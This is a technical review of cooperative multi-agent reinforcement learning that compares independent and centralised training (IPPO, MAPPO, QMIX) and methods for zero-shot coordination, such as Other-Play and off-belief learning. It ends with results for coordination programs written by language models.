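Optimistic learners give good outcomes more weight than their frequency alone would justify. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a form of risk-seeking. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that such learners are good at finding cooperation but lose it when a partner's behaviour is noisy. They call this the "Optimist's Hangover".

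The main example is a repeated stag hunt in which catching a stag together gives each hunter 5, hunting hare gives 2, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 5. Hunting stag has the higher average payoff only if the partner also hunts stag more than 70% of the time. Suppose two agents have learned to hunt stag, but one explores so much that it hunts stag less than 70% of the time. The other then starts to prefer hare, which gives the first a reason to switch too.

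Whether this happens to an optimistic learner depends on its learning rule. A lenient learner whose temperatures have fallen learns from nearly all its rewards, so it stops hunting stag once its partner hunts stag less than about 70% of the time. For a hysteretic learner with rates of 0.1 and 0.01, the estimate for stag stays above 2 until the partner hunts stag less than about 19% of the time, so it is much harder to drive away from cooperation than a plain learner. But it may keep cooperating when it would do better not to. With a partner that hunts stag 20% of the time, it would keep hunting stag for an average reward of −3 when hunting hare would yield 2.

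Making agents more cautious about uncertain rewards would not help. If an agent subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation from the value of hunting stag, its threshold rises from 70% to about 74%. Ganguly and colleagues instead make the agent learn less from stag hunts when its partner is unpredictable. The agent estimates the probability p that its partner will hunt stag and multiplies the advantage of each of its own stag hunts by

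1 / (1 + β p(1 − p))

where β sets the strength of the effect. With β = 1, the factor is 0.83 at p = 0.7 and 1 when the partner always hunts stag. To estimate p, the agent has to observe its partner's actions, so it is not an independent learner in the strict sense.

Ganguly and colleagues report that a β of 1 lowers the threshold in this game from 0.70 to 0.58, but the formula in their theorem gives 0.68. Even this smaller drop depends on what the agent compares its rewards with. If it uses the average reward of its current policy, the factor changes the size of the expected update but not its direction, and the threshold stays at 0.70. The threshold falls only if the comparison still includes high rewards from earlier cooperation, in which case the method would delay a collapse more than prevent it.

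In the main experiment, agents using the method settled on hunting stag, while ordinary PPO did so about 63% of the time. But their partner, instead of learning, drew a new random strategy at every step, with neither action favoured on average. With the payoffs above, hunting stag against such a partner would earn 0 on average and hunting hare 2, so hunting stag more often would not be a sign of better learning.

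Ganguly and colleagues did not test hysteretic or lenient learners, so there is still no direct evidence for the claim that these learners lose cooperation. In another of their experiments, up to 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise. Cautious agents ended up hunting stag only about half the time, but ordinary learners with no protection against noise still did so more than 90% of the time.

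## Choosing between independent and centralised training

Optimistic and lenient rules change what an agent learns from its rewards, but the agent still sees only its own part of the task. When a team trains in a simulator, every agent's observations and actions are available, and centralised training lets the learners use them, although each agent acts on its own observations after training. The extra information usually goes into a critic that takes input from all the agents, or into a joint value built from the agents' individual values.

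### A critic that sees all the agents

Methods such as PPO train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected reward, which PPO uses to calculate each action's advantage. Agents don't use the critic after training, so its input can include information they won't have when they act. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) call PPO with such a critic MAPPO (multi-agent PPO). If the critic sees only the agent's own observations, they call it IPPO (independent PPO). The policies take the same input in both.

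Suppose a robot holds a door open for a partner it cannot see. The pair receives a reward of 10 if the partner is close enough to get through, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. A critic given only the robot's observations estimates a return of 5, so holding the door has an advantage of 5 in half the episodes and −5 in the rest, although the robot did the same thing every time. A centralised critic that is also given the partner's position estimates 10 or 0 correctly, so the advantage is 0 in both cases and no longer includes noise from the partner's position.

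### A joint value built from individual values

Centralised Q-learning has to deal with the rapid growth in joint actions as a team gets larger. Agents that see different things also could not each look up the best joint action. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) give each agent its own Q-network and train the sum of their estimates to predict the team's reward. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) writes this joint value as

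Q_tot(s, u) = Q₁(s, u₁) + Q₂(s, u₂) + … + Qₙ(s, uₙ)

where u is the joint action. The sum is highest when every term is highest. If each agent picks its own best action, the team therefore takes the joint action with the highest Q_tot.

Value decomposition networks (VDN), a centralised training method, are mainly meant to solve credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a team reward. Suppose a team earns 6 when robot 1 works and another 4 when robot 2 works. If robot 2 learns independently, it values idling at 6 when robot 1 always works and at 0 when robot 1 stops. Under VDN, robot 1's network can account for the 6 and robot 2's for the 4, and neither estimate has to change when the other robot changes its behaviour.

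A sum cannot describe every team task. If two robots earn 10 for pushing a heavy door together and 0 otherwise, no individual values for pushing and waiting add up to the right total for all four combinations of actions. In *QMIX* (2018), Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced a method of the same name that requires only that the joint value never falls when an individual value rises. For the door, each robot could value pushing at 10 and waiting at 0, with a joint value of max(0, Q₁ + Q₂ − 10). A mixing network with no negative weights learns how to combine the values. Another network sets those weights from the full state, so the combination can vary with the situation. A longer account, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the mixing network exchanges only action values and gradients with the agents, so a team with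 limited communication could still train this way.

QMIX cannot represent the climbing game because its mixing network has to rank agent 1's actions the same way whatever agent 2 plays. In this game, agent 1 earns more from a than from b when agent 2 plays a (11 against −30), but more from b when agent 2 plays b (7 against −30). Even the matching game breaks this condition. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that QMIX may not approximate the true joint values accurately in every problem.

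VDN also makes the same error as independent learners. If all nine joint actions of the climbing game occur equally often, the best-fitting sum of the agents' individual values is about 8.8 for (c, c), whose true payoff is 5, and about −9.2 for (a, a), whose true payoff is 11, so the agents would choose (c, c).

### Independent PPO on the StarCraft maps

By 2020 most new methods for cooperative teams used centralised training, and researchers usually compared them on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). SMAC is a set of StarCraft II battles like those Foerster and colleagues used, with one agent for each unit. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested IPPO on 16 of the maps at the hardest difficulty.

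Every agent received the team reward, and all agents shared the weights of one actor and one critic. For each agent, the critic's input was only that agent's observations, usually the last four. Because the agents shared weights, they were independent only in the looser sense that became common after Tan.

PPO makes several updates from each batch of experience. For each recorded action it computes w, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. If A is the action's advantage, each agent maximises the average of

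min( w × A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where clip raises w to 0.8 if it is lower and cuts it to 1.2 if it is higher. Suppose an agent took an action with a probability of 50% and the result was good. Raising the probability above 60% then brings no further gain. After a bad result, lowering it below 40% brings none either. This discourages each agent from changing its policy sharply before it collects new experience, so its partners face a more gradual change.

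Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared IPPO's median win rates after 10 million steps with MAPPO figures from a concurrent paper. On the map "corridor", IPPO won 80% of battles and MAPPO won none. On "6h_vs_8z", with six hydralisks against eight zealots, IPPO won 60% and MAPPO 8.95%. On "3s5z_vs_3s6z", where the enemy has one extra zealot, IPPO won 90% and MAPPO 80%. IPPO also beat QMIX on these three hard maps.

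The MAPPO figures came from a different implementation, which could have caused the gap. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore gave their own critics the full state as well, and performance fell substantially on a selection of hard maps. They cited Tan's observation that extra information can slow learning by giving an agent more to learn about.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps tested. Clipping the policy was essential, while a similar limit on changes to the critic helped only on some maps. Training the unclipped version at a lower learning rate did not recover the lost performance, which suggests that clipping does more than slow learning down. The researchers suggest that it suppresses disastrous updates and so protects agents from some of the non-stationarity they cause each other. The experiments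 did not measure how much the partners' policies changed, so they support this explanation less directly than they support the importance of clipping.

Independent PPO was still vulnerable to relative overgeneralisation. It failed this way in a stag hunt with a penalty of −2, as did several methods that build a joint value. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concluded that the StarCraft maps do not present this problem, perhaps because agents in a battle can coordinate in a series of easy steps instead of all at once. They asked whether the problem matters much in practice. Success on one benchmark can't settle that, since independent PPO would still be vulnerable in a task that heavily penalises mismatched actions.

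### What careful tuning changed

Yu and colleagues tuned MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX with equally large hyperparameter searches. They also gave MAPPO's critic each agent's own observations along with the global state. The table shows median win rates over six training runs on four of their 23 maps.

| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
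| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |

On corridor, IPPO's reported lead of 80 points became a 1.6-point lead for MAPPO. MAPPO's earlier score of zero evidently came from the implementation or its settings, not from centralised critics in general. IPPO stayed within four points of MAPPO on every map except 27m_vs_30m, which supports the claim that independent learning can do well on these maps, but not the claim that it does better than centralised training.

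Small choices still seemed to matter. A version of MAPPO whose critic received some redundant information had a win rate of only 63.3% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. However, the standard deviation was 19 points for this version and 34 for the better one, so even this difference is uncertain with six runs.

Yu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for MAPPO in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89, but MAPPO led by 0.52 points with three players, 1.05 with four and 2.29 with five. In their football tasks, each agent's observation described the whole state, so IPPO and MAPPO were the same method.

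### How much the StarCraft maps test

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) questioned what success on the original SMAC maps means. They trained agents that saw only the time step and their own label. Such agents can learn little more than a fixed sequence of actions, yet on several maps they won as often as agents with normal observations. Units start in the same places every time, and the battles vary little.

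Without observations, neither MAPPO nor QMIX could learn a good policy on four maps: 5m_vs_6m, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. IPPO had beaten the reported MAPPO figures on the last three. This criticism therefore weakens the evidence from the easier maps but not from those three, where agents do seem to need to react to what they see.

Ellis and colleagues also argue that partial observability is meaningful only if one agent sees something that another needs and cannot work out for itself. Units on the original SMAC maps see so far that this seldom happens, so a central critic has little to add. SMACv2 randomises the teams and starting positions. In its hardest version, only the first unit to spot an enemy is certain to see it, and the others have to infer the enemy's position from that unit's behaviour.

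### Why a central critic misses the best outcome of the climbing game

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a critic that knows the value of every joint action helps agents no more, on average, than independent critics do. Such a critic is therefore no better, on average, at leading agents to (a, a) in the climbing game.

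Take agent 1 with a partner that chooses at random. An independent critic learns that action a is worth −6.33 and uses this value whenever agent 1 plays a. A central critic learns the payoff table itself. When agent 1 plays a, this critic supplies 11, −30 or 0, depending on what agent 2 did. Those three values also average −6.33, so the expected update is the same. In general,

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

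where hᵢ and aᵢ are one agent's history and action, and h and a are those of the whole team. The independent critic averages over the partners while it learns. The central critic leaves that averaging to the policy update, because an agent that acts alone cannot make its choice depend on what its partner is about to do.

In 50 runs of the climbing game per method, agents trained with either kind of critic reached (c, c), whereas a single controller that chose both actions always found (a, a). MAPPO's critic helps even less here, because it estimates the value of states rather than joint actions, and the game has only one state. This fits experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which ordinary MAPPO missed the best outcome.

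Lyu and colleagues also proved that a central critic of joint actions makes single updates at least as noisy as an independent critic does. In the example, the independent critic always supplies −6.33, while the central critic's values have a standard deviation of 17.3. This result is consistent with the example of the robot at the door because MAPPO subtracts its critic's estimate from the reward received, which can cancel noise, whereas the critics in the proof supply the value that drives the update.

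The proofs assume that both critics are already accurate, but in practice the central critic is easier to keep accurate. If agent 2 starts playing action a more often, the independent critic has to relearn what a is worth to agent 1, while the central critic's entries of 11, −30 and 0 stay correct. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between a central critic, which is easier to learn, and independent critics, which give less noisy updates.

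A critic given only the true state can mislead the agents because it lacks what they have observed. In one example from Lyu and colleagues, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and two agents can listen for it before opening one. The state records where the tiger is but not how much the agents have heard. For one simple pair of policies, a state-only critic assigns listening a value of −18.2 even after both agents have twice heard the tiger on the left. By then they are 99.9% sure which door to open to earn a reward of 20. For an unfamiliar task, Lyu and colleagues recommend defaulting to a critic given both the state and the agents' histories.

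In most of the experiments, independent critics and central critics based on histories performed about the same. One exception was the tiger task, where agents trained with the central critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, the central critic did worse than independent critics when the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells. In another task, two agents could push a box to a near target for a reward of 10 or a far one for 100. Agents trained with either kind of critic chose the near target. Agents trained with a critic that used only the state reached the far one, so that critic's bias happened to help.

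### Comparisons from 2026

*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a battle simulator in which the designer controls how much each agent can see. Units have a fan-shaped field of view and must turn to look around. IPPO beat MAPPO in three of eight scenarios (crossfire, vsrangers and ambush), where an agent's own view contains most of what it needs. In the ribbon scenario, agents start with views that do not overlap, and enemies approach from their blind spots. After a billion steps, MAPPO won nearly every battle there, while IPPO still struggled.

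To find out why, Lee, Oh and Lee compared each critic's estimates with the average result of 128 continuations from the same position. The central critic was much more accurate where agents needed information they could not see, and had little or no advantage elsewhere. Across the eight scenarios, the method with the smaller error also tended to get a higher return, with a correlation of −0.82 between the differences in error and in return. Higher returns may partly cause the smaller errors, since a team that wins reliably is easier to predict. MAPPO and IPPO also used the same training settings, so tuning them separately might change some of the results, as it did on the StarCraft maps.

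In games where interests partly conflict, whether independent or centralised training did better depended on the type of game. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, trained 16 algorithms in 20 simulated business relationships, such as alliances and shared software projects. Each agent's reward combined its own payoff with a weighted share of its partners' payoffs. The table compares the best independent algorithm with the best centralised one for each type of game. A positive figure means the independent algorithm earned more.

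| What the game is about | Independent lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

The last result could be chance. Pant and Yu suggest that central critics struggle where the agents' own actions keep changing trust or loyalty, but they did not test this explanation separately. The table also compares different algorithms, so some of the lead may come from the algorithm rather than from independent training. An independent version of soft actor-critic was the best independent method in every row, while three different methods were the best centralised method across the rows.

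The ranking also depended on the reward scheme. In a game modelled on Apple's App Store, independent learning led by 8.1% when each agent received only its own payoff. Centralised training led by 1.7% when partners' payoffs counted in part, and by 3.5% when all agents shared one reward. Moving from the first scheme to the second changed the leader in 11 of the 20 games. A ranking from games with individual rewards is therefore weak evidence about which method suits a team with a common payoff.

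Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, returned to Q-tables and a hunt much like Tan's, with two predators and two prey that also learned. Independent learners each had their own table. The centralised learner kept one table per team over 25 joint actions, but each agent chose its move by averaging over everything its partner might do, which discarded the extra detail in the larger table. The centralised learner did worse in both roles. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make their captures, and its prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps.

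In a variant, each predator took its part of the joint action with the highest value in the table. On a 5 × 5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On an 8 × 8 grid, it made the predators 6 to 15% slower. In 80 to 94% of visits to a state on the larger grid, the highest-valued joint action was one the team had never tried there, compared with 14 to 27% on the smaller grid. Untried actions kept their starting value of zero, which was often higher than the values of tried actions because most rewards were negative.

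Atif and colleagues also found that which method was faster could depend on how the code broke ties between equally valued actions. The usual code for independent learners took the first action in the list, while the centralised learner chose at random. With these rules, independent self-play gave faster captures on the larger grid in five of six settings. When both methods chose at random, centralised self-play was faster in five of the six. One predator could catch a prey alone in all these experiments, so they provide little evidence about tasks that no agent can complete alone.

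### Task features that favour each choice

Independent training is the natural choice when agents have to learn outside a simulator and cannot pool their data, and Lyu and colleagues recommend independent critics in that case. It is also a good starting point if each agent can see what matters for its own decisions. IPPO is quick to try. In the TABX scenarios, it trained in 4 to 8 minutes, compared with 7 to 13 for MAPPO and 24 to 57 for QMIX.

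A central critic helps more when agents hold different pieces of information that affect the team's reward, as in Hanabi and the ribbon scenario. However, giving the agents memory may be enough. In their 2021 experiments, Lee and colleagues trained two agents to each reach a landmark that only its partner knew. Independent Q-networks without memory did poorly, but a recurrent version scored about as well as the centralised methods.

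The number of agents is a less reliable guide. MAPPO's lead in Hanabi grew with the number of players, and its largest lead on the StarCraft maps came with 27 units. Yet both methods had a median win rate of 100% on a map with 25 units. More partners make a local critic's estimates noisier, but they also give a central critic a larger input and more variation in its values.

QMIX suits teams in which an action that is good for one agent stays good whatever the others do. A shared reward alone is not a reason to choose it. When Lee and colleagues replaced individual rewards with a team reward in the video game Space Invaders, their independent learners did no worse.

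If the team's problem is a heavy penalty for mismatched actions, neither a central critic nor QMIX addresses the cause. An optimistic learning rule may help. A single controller for all the agents may also help if they can communicate while acting and there are few enough joint actions to try each one many times.

When the choice remains unclear, a designer can train IPPO first and test its critic as Lee, Oh and Lee did, by playing out many continuations from the same positions and comparing the average results with the critic's estimates. If the estimates are close, a central critic has little to correct. If they are far off, MAPPO is worth training too, with equal tuning and the same code except for the critic's input.

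## Testing the agents with partners from other training runs

A team that relies on an arbitrary convention can pass every check described so far, because its score is high and steady and no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The weakness appears only when an agent plays with a partner from outside its training run. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for cooperating with such a partner without any practice together.

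### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two strangers who each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they get 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

Agents trained in self-play learn to pull one of the nine levers worth 1 point, and they score 1 every time with their training partners. These nine levers are interchangeable, so chance decides which one a run settles on. Two agents from different runs choose the same lever with a probability of 1/9 and average 0.11 points. They would have scored 0.9 if both had pulled the tenth lever, which is the only one that agents that had not trained together could both single out from a description of the game.

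Maximising the training score does not favour the tenth lever, because both players choosing it is an inferior equilibrium. The lever is a good choice only if enough partners choose it too. Suppose a share p of partners pull the tenth lever and the others choose evenly among the nine. The tenth lever then has an expected score of 0.9p and each of the others has an expected score of (1 − p)/9, so the tenth is better once p exceeds about 11%.

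### Filling in a cross-play matrix

A designer can test for an arbitrary convention without understanding what the agents have learned:

1. Train several teams with the same settings but different random seeds, and save their policies.
2. Switch off learning and exploration, and pair the first agent of every team with the second agent of every team. Enter the average scores in a table with one row and one column per team.
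3. Compare the average of the diagonal, where the agents play with their own partners, with the average of all the other entries.

Suppose that four runs of the matching game end with two teams on a0 and b0 and two on a1 and b1. The table then looks like this:

| | B from run 1 | B from run 2 | B from run 3 | B from run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A from run 1** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **A from run 2** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
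| **A from run 3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **A from run 4** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal averages 10 and the other entries average 3.3. With many runs, the off-diagonal average would approach 5. The blocks of high scores also show which runs share a convention, which you can't tell from the averages alone.

A small gap between the two averages is a good sign only if both are high. For example, agents that toss coins in the matching game score 5 with any partner, so they have no gap. A large gap can have more than one cause, since an agent that is bad at the task lowers the score of every agent it is paired with. Low scores on the diagonal help to identify such agents.

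The entries are not independent measurements, because each run appears in many of them. Eight runs form 28 pairs, and three weak runs would affect 18 of those pairs. The average over all pairs is still a fair estimate, but an error bar that treats them as 28 separate experiments will be too narrow. To estimate errors in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each seed with only one other seed of the same implementation. They also found that cross-play scores tend to form separate clusters, so a test with few seeds may miss some of them.

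### Private conventions in Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game. A hint often leaves open what the partner should do, so players score much better if they agree on what hints mean beyond their literal content.

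Hu and colleagues trained 12 self-play models, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The models averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. One agent used a hint about a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with an existing self-play agent. The pairs averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The same agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Good cross-play between seeds is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cooperate well with people.

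Micah Carroll and colleagues had reported a similar problem in 2019 with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals together. Agents trained in self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but people generally did better with agents that had trained with a model of human play. This approach requires recordings of human players, and researchers have since looked for methods that don't need them.

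### Relabelling the game during training

Hu and colleagues' own method, Other-Play, requires a list of the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Before each episode, the program draws a symmetry φ at random and applies it to what one agent observes and does. Training then maximises the average, over all symmetries, of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

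where J is the expected score and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls lever 3 meets a partner whose "lever 3" may be any of the nine, so it averages 0.11. The tenth lever pays a different amount and keeps its label, so pulling it earns 0.9. Agents trained with Other-Play chose the tenth lever and coordinated with agents from other runs.

In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. Other-Play uses them to prevent the agents from giving blue a meaning that red doesn't have, which raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable, the average was 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. The self-play score hardly changed. The board game players averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the ordinary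 self-play agent. They did better with the Other-Play agent in 15 of 20 deals, but still lost all their lives in 45% of games with it.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. Agents can still agree that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", and the worst partner in Hu and colleagues' tests had learned this convention. Ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 must be played before a 2, so relabelling does not remove conventions about ranks. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with Other-Play tend to hint at a card's rank to tell the partner to play it.

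Removing arbitrary choices doesn't give the agents a better one if no option in the game stands out as the tenth lever does. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) use a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Once colours and positions carry no information, two agents that choose separately match 20% of the time. The researchers let each agent see which parts of the image its partner's network is weighting most heavily, and train it to attend to the same objects. The agents can then settle on a card during the game, as two people might by following each other's gaze. These agents had the highest cross-play scores in this game and in two larger ones. The method works only with partners that make their attention visible.

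Two companies that agreed to use Other-Play would still write their own implementations. Wolski and colleagues tested whether differences between implementations matter in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players peek at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. They trained 176 policies with 22 implementations of Other-Play, which differed in details such as the type of network, the number of layers and the learning-rate schedule. They dropped the eleven implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play. Among the remaining eleven, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 between implementations.

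The 95% confidence intervals, 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, overlap. This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, at least for Other-Play with independent PPO in Yokai. However, the implementations were variations on one program, and companies working separately might also disagree about which symmetries the game has.

### Reading actions literally

Off-belief learning removes conventions without a list of symmetries. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game that shows why this is useful. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. The pair earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can end the game and earn the pair 1 point.

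In this game, Alice can use a light to tell her partner whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Agents trained together through self-play use the light and score 10. But half the training runs learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog, so pairs from different runs average about 0. If Alice instead gives up some points to show her partner the animal, the pair scores 7 without having to agree on a code.

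In off-belief learning, each agent interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy had chosen them. At level 1, the base policy acts at random, so Bob assumes that Alice switches the light at random and learns nothing from it. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he would end the game for a reward of 1. Alice therefore earns more by showing the animal, and the pair scores 7 in every run. At each higher level, the agents interpret past actions as if agents one level below had chosen them, which lets them add conventions that follow from that level.

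This requires a simulator that can generate imagined states consistent with what an agent has seen, and each level adds training time. In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues' level-6 agents averaged 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play. One training run took more than 240 hours on a single graphics processor.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured how much these agents rely on conventions. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The convention gap is this probability minus the actual failure rate, averaged over many plays. It rose from 1.6 percentage points for level-1 agents to 21.7 for level-5 agents.

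Three-quarters of the level-5 gap came from cards played immediately after a hint about their colour. A colour hint doesn't state a card's rank, so 41% of these plays should have failed if the hints carried only their literal meaning. Fewer than 1% did, because the partner used colour hints to mark playable cards. A partner that merely tends to hint at useful cards would also produce a gap, so the gap does not prove that the agents share a code.

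Preventing a single habit does not reliably show how much a team depends on it. Fukushima and Puphal tested the eight situations that contributed most to the level-5 gap. Blocking them one at a time caused losses that added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight at once caused a loss of 1.84 points. With only one blocked, the agents could convey much of the same information in other ways.

### Rewarding randomness

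Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary independent PPO can also produce compatible agents if its entropy bonus is weighted much more heavily than usual. PPO normally includes a small bonus for the entropy of the policy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. The entropy is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action and highest for one that chooses uniformly at random.

In the matching game, suppose that B plays b0 with probability q, and that the bonus is λ times the entropy. A's best policy is then the Boltzmann rule with λ as its temperature, which gives a0 a probability of

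1 / (1 + e^(−10(2q − 1)/λ))

At λ = 2, both agents can settle on playing their half of a convention about 99% of the time, and at λ = 4 about 86%. Above λ = 5, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose by coin toss, so every run ends at the same policy.

Forkel and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists in every cooperative game of finite length with finitely many states and actions. Above it, learners reach the same policies from any starting point, and those policies treat interchangeable options alike. The proof assumes that policies are stored in tables and that gradients are exact. An earlier version also covered gradients estimated from sampled play, but the researchers found an error in that part and now state it as a conjecture.

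Agents trained this way play too randomly to score well, so Forkel and colleagues have them always take their most probable action after training. The table gives the resulting averages for independent PPO in Hanabi, from four or five seeds per setting. The higher coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

| Players | Coefficient 0.01: self-play | Coefficient 0.01: cross-play | Higher coefficient: self-play | Higher coefficient: cross-play |
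|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. Forkel and colleagues had picked 0.05 from earlier trials, but they trained new seeds for the table, so lucky seeds do not explain the result. A designer who tuned the coefficient on self-play alone would have chosen 0.01 in every row of the table.

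The method favours actions that do well with a partner that plays almost at random, the same tendency that misleads independent learners in the climbing game. In another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two actions earn 2 if the agents match and lose 2 if they mismatch, while a third earns 1 whatever the partner does. The third action is best with a random partner, and agents with a high entropy bonus learn it. In the lever game, the same tendency leads to the wrong choice, because with a random partner the tenth lever earns 0.09 and each of the others earns 0.1. Above the threshold, the agents slightly prefer the nine interchangeable levers. If they then take their most probable action, agents from different runs again have only a 1-in-9 chance of matching.

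High entropy can also rule out a good policy that requires precision. If showing the animal reduces the reward by 8 instead of 3, it is still the best choice for strangers, with a total of 2. But it beats ending the game only if Bob then earns more than 9 on average, so he must name the visible animal almost every time. With enough entropy to remove the private code, Bob is too unreliable, and Alice ends the game for a reward of 1. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy bonus was so high that the agents could hardly learn.

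### Training against a population

A designer can also prepare an agent for many arbitrary conventions instead of avoiding them. In fictitious co-play, the designer trains several self-play teams, saves copies from different stages of training, and trains a new agent with partners drawn from this collection. The agent needs a memory so that it can recognise its partner's convention during a game and follow it. It will be prepared for new partners only if they resemble those in the collection. Training with varied partners also helped agents cooperate in social dilemmas.

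An agent trained this way learns to follow its partner even when the partner would have been willing to switch to a better convention. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) address this by adding partners that can adapt to some conventions but not all. They compute a cross-play matrix for a set of self-play agents and group those that score well with the same partners, treating each group as one convention. They then train adaptable agents on random selections of these groups, and train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptable partners.

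The resulting agent tests whether its partner can switch to a better convention. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, and the partner starts with a convention that yields a reward of 6 per round when a better one would yield 10. An agent that follows the partner's convention earns 120. An agent that tries the better convention for the first four rounds, with no reward in those rounds, earns 160 if the partner then switches and 96 if it doesn't. In this example, trying the better convention raises the average reward if more than 37.5% of partners can switch.

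Sriraman and colleagues report that when conventions differ in value, their agent gains 10–50% with adaptable partners and loses 0–5% with fixed ones. In a repeated matching game where every convention had a different value, it scored 52.6 on a normalised scale with adaptable partners, compared with 24.0 for fictitious co-play and 48.1 for the best alternative. With fixed partners it scored 36.6, compared with 37.4 for fictitious co-play. The loss was sometimes above the reported range. In one version of a manufacturing game with fixed partners, the better variant of their agent scored 74.3, while the best alternative scored 81.3.

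### Programs written by language models

The highest cross-play scores in Yokai and in Overcooked V2, a version of Overcooked designed for testing coordination between strangers, now come from programs written by language models rather than agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would cooperate with an unknown partner. The models could test their programs by playing the game, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to try its programs with. The models had no access to the internet, the simulator's code, or the programs and results from other runs. The table shows results for an Overcooked V2 kitchen in which only one cook knows the recipe, and for nine-card Yokai with perfect memory.

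| Method | Overcooked V2: self-play | Overcooked V2: cross-play | Yokai: self-play | Yokai: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 172 | 36 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

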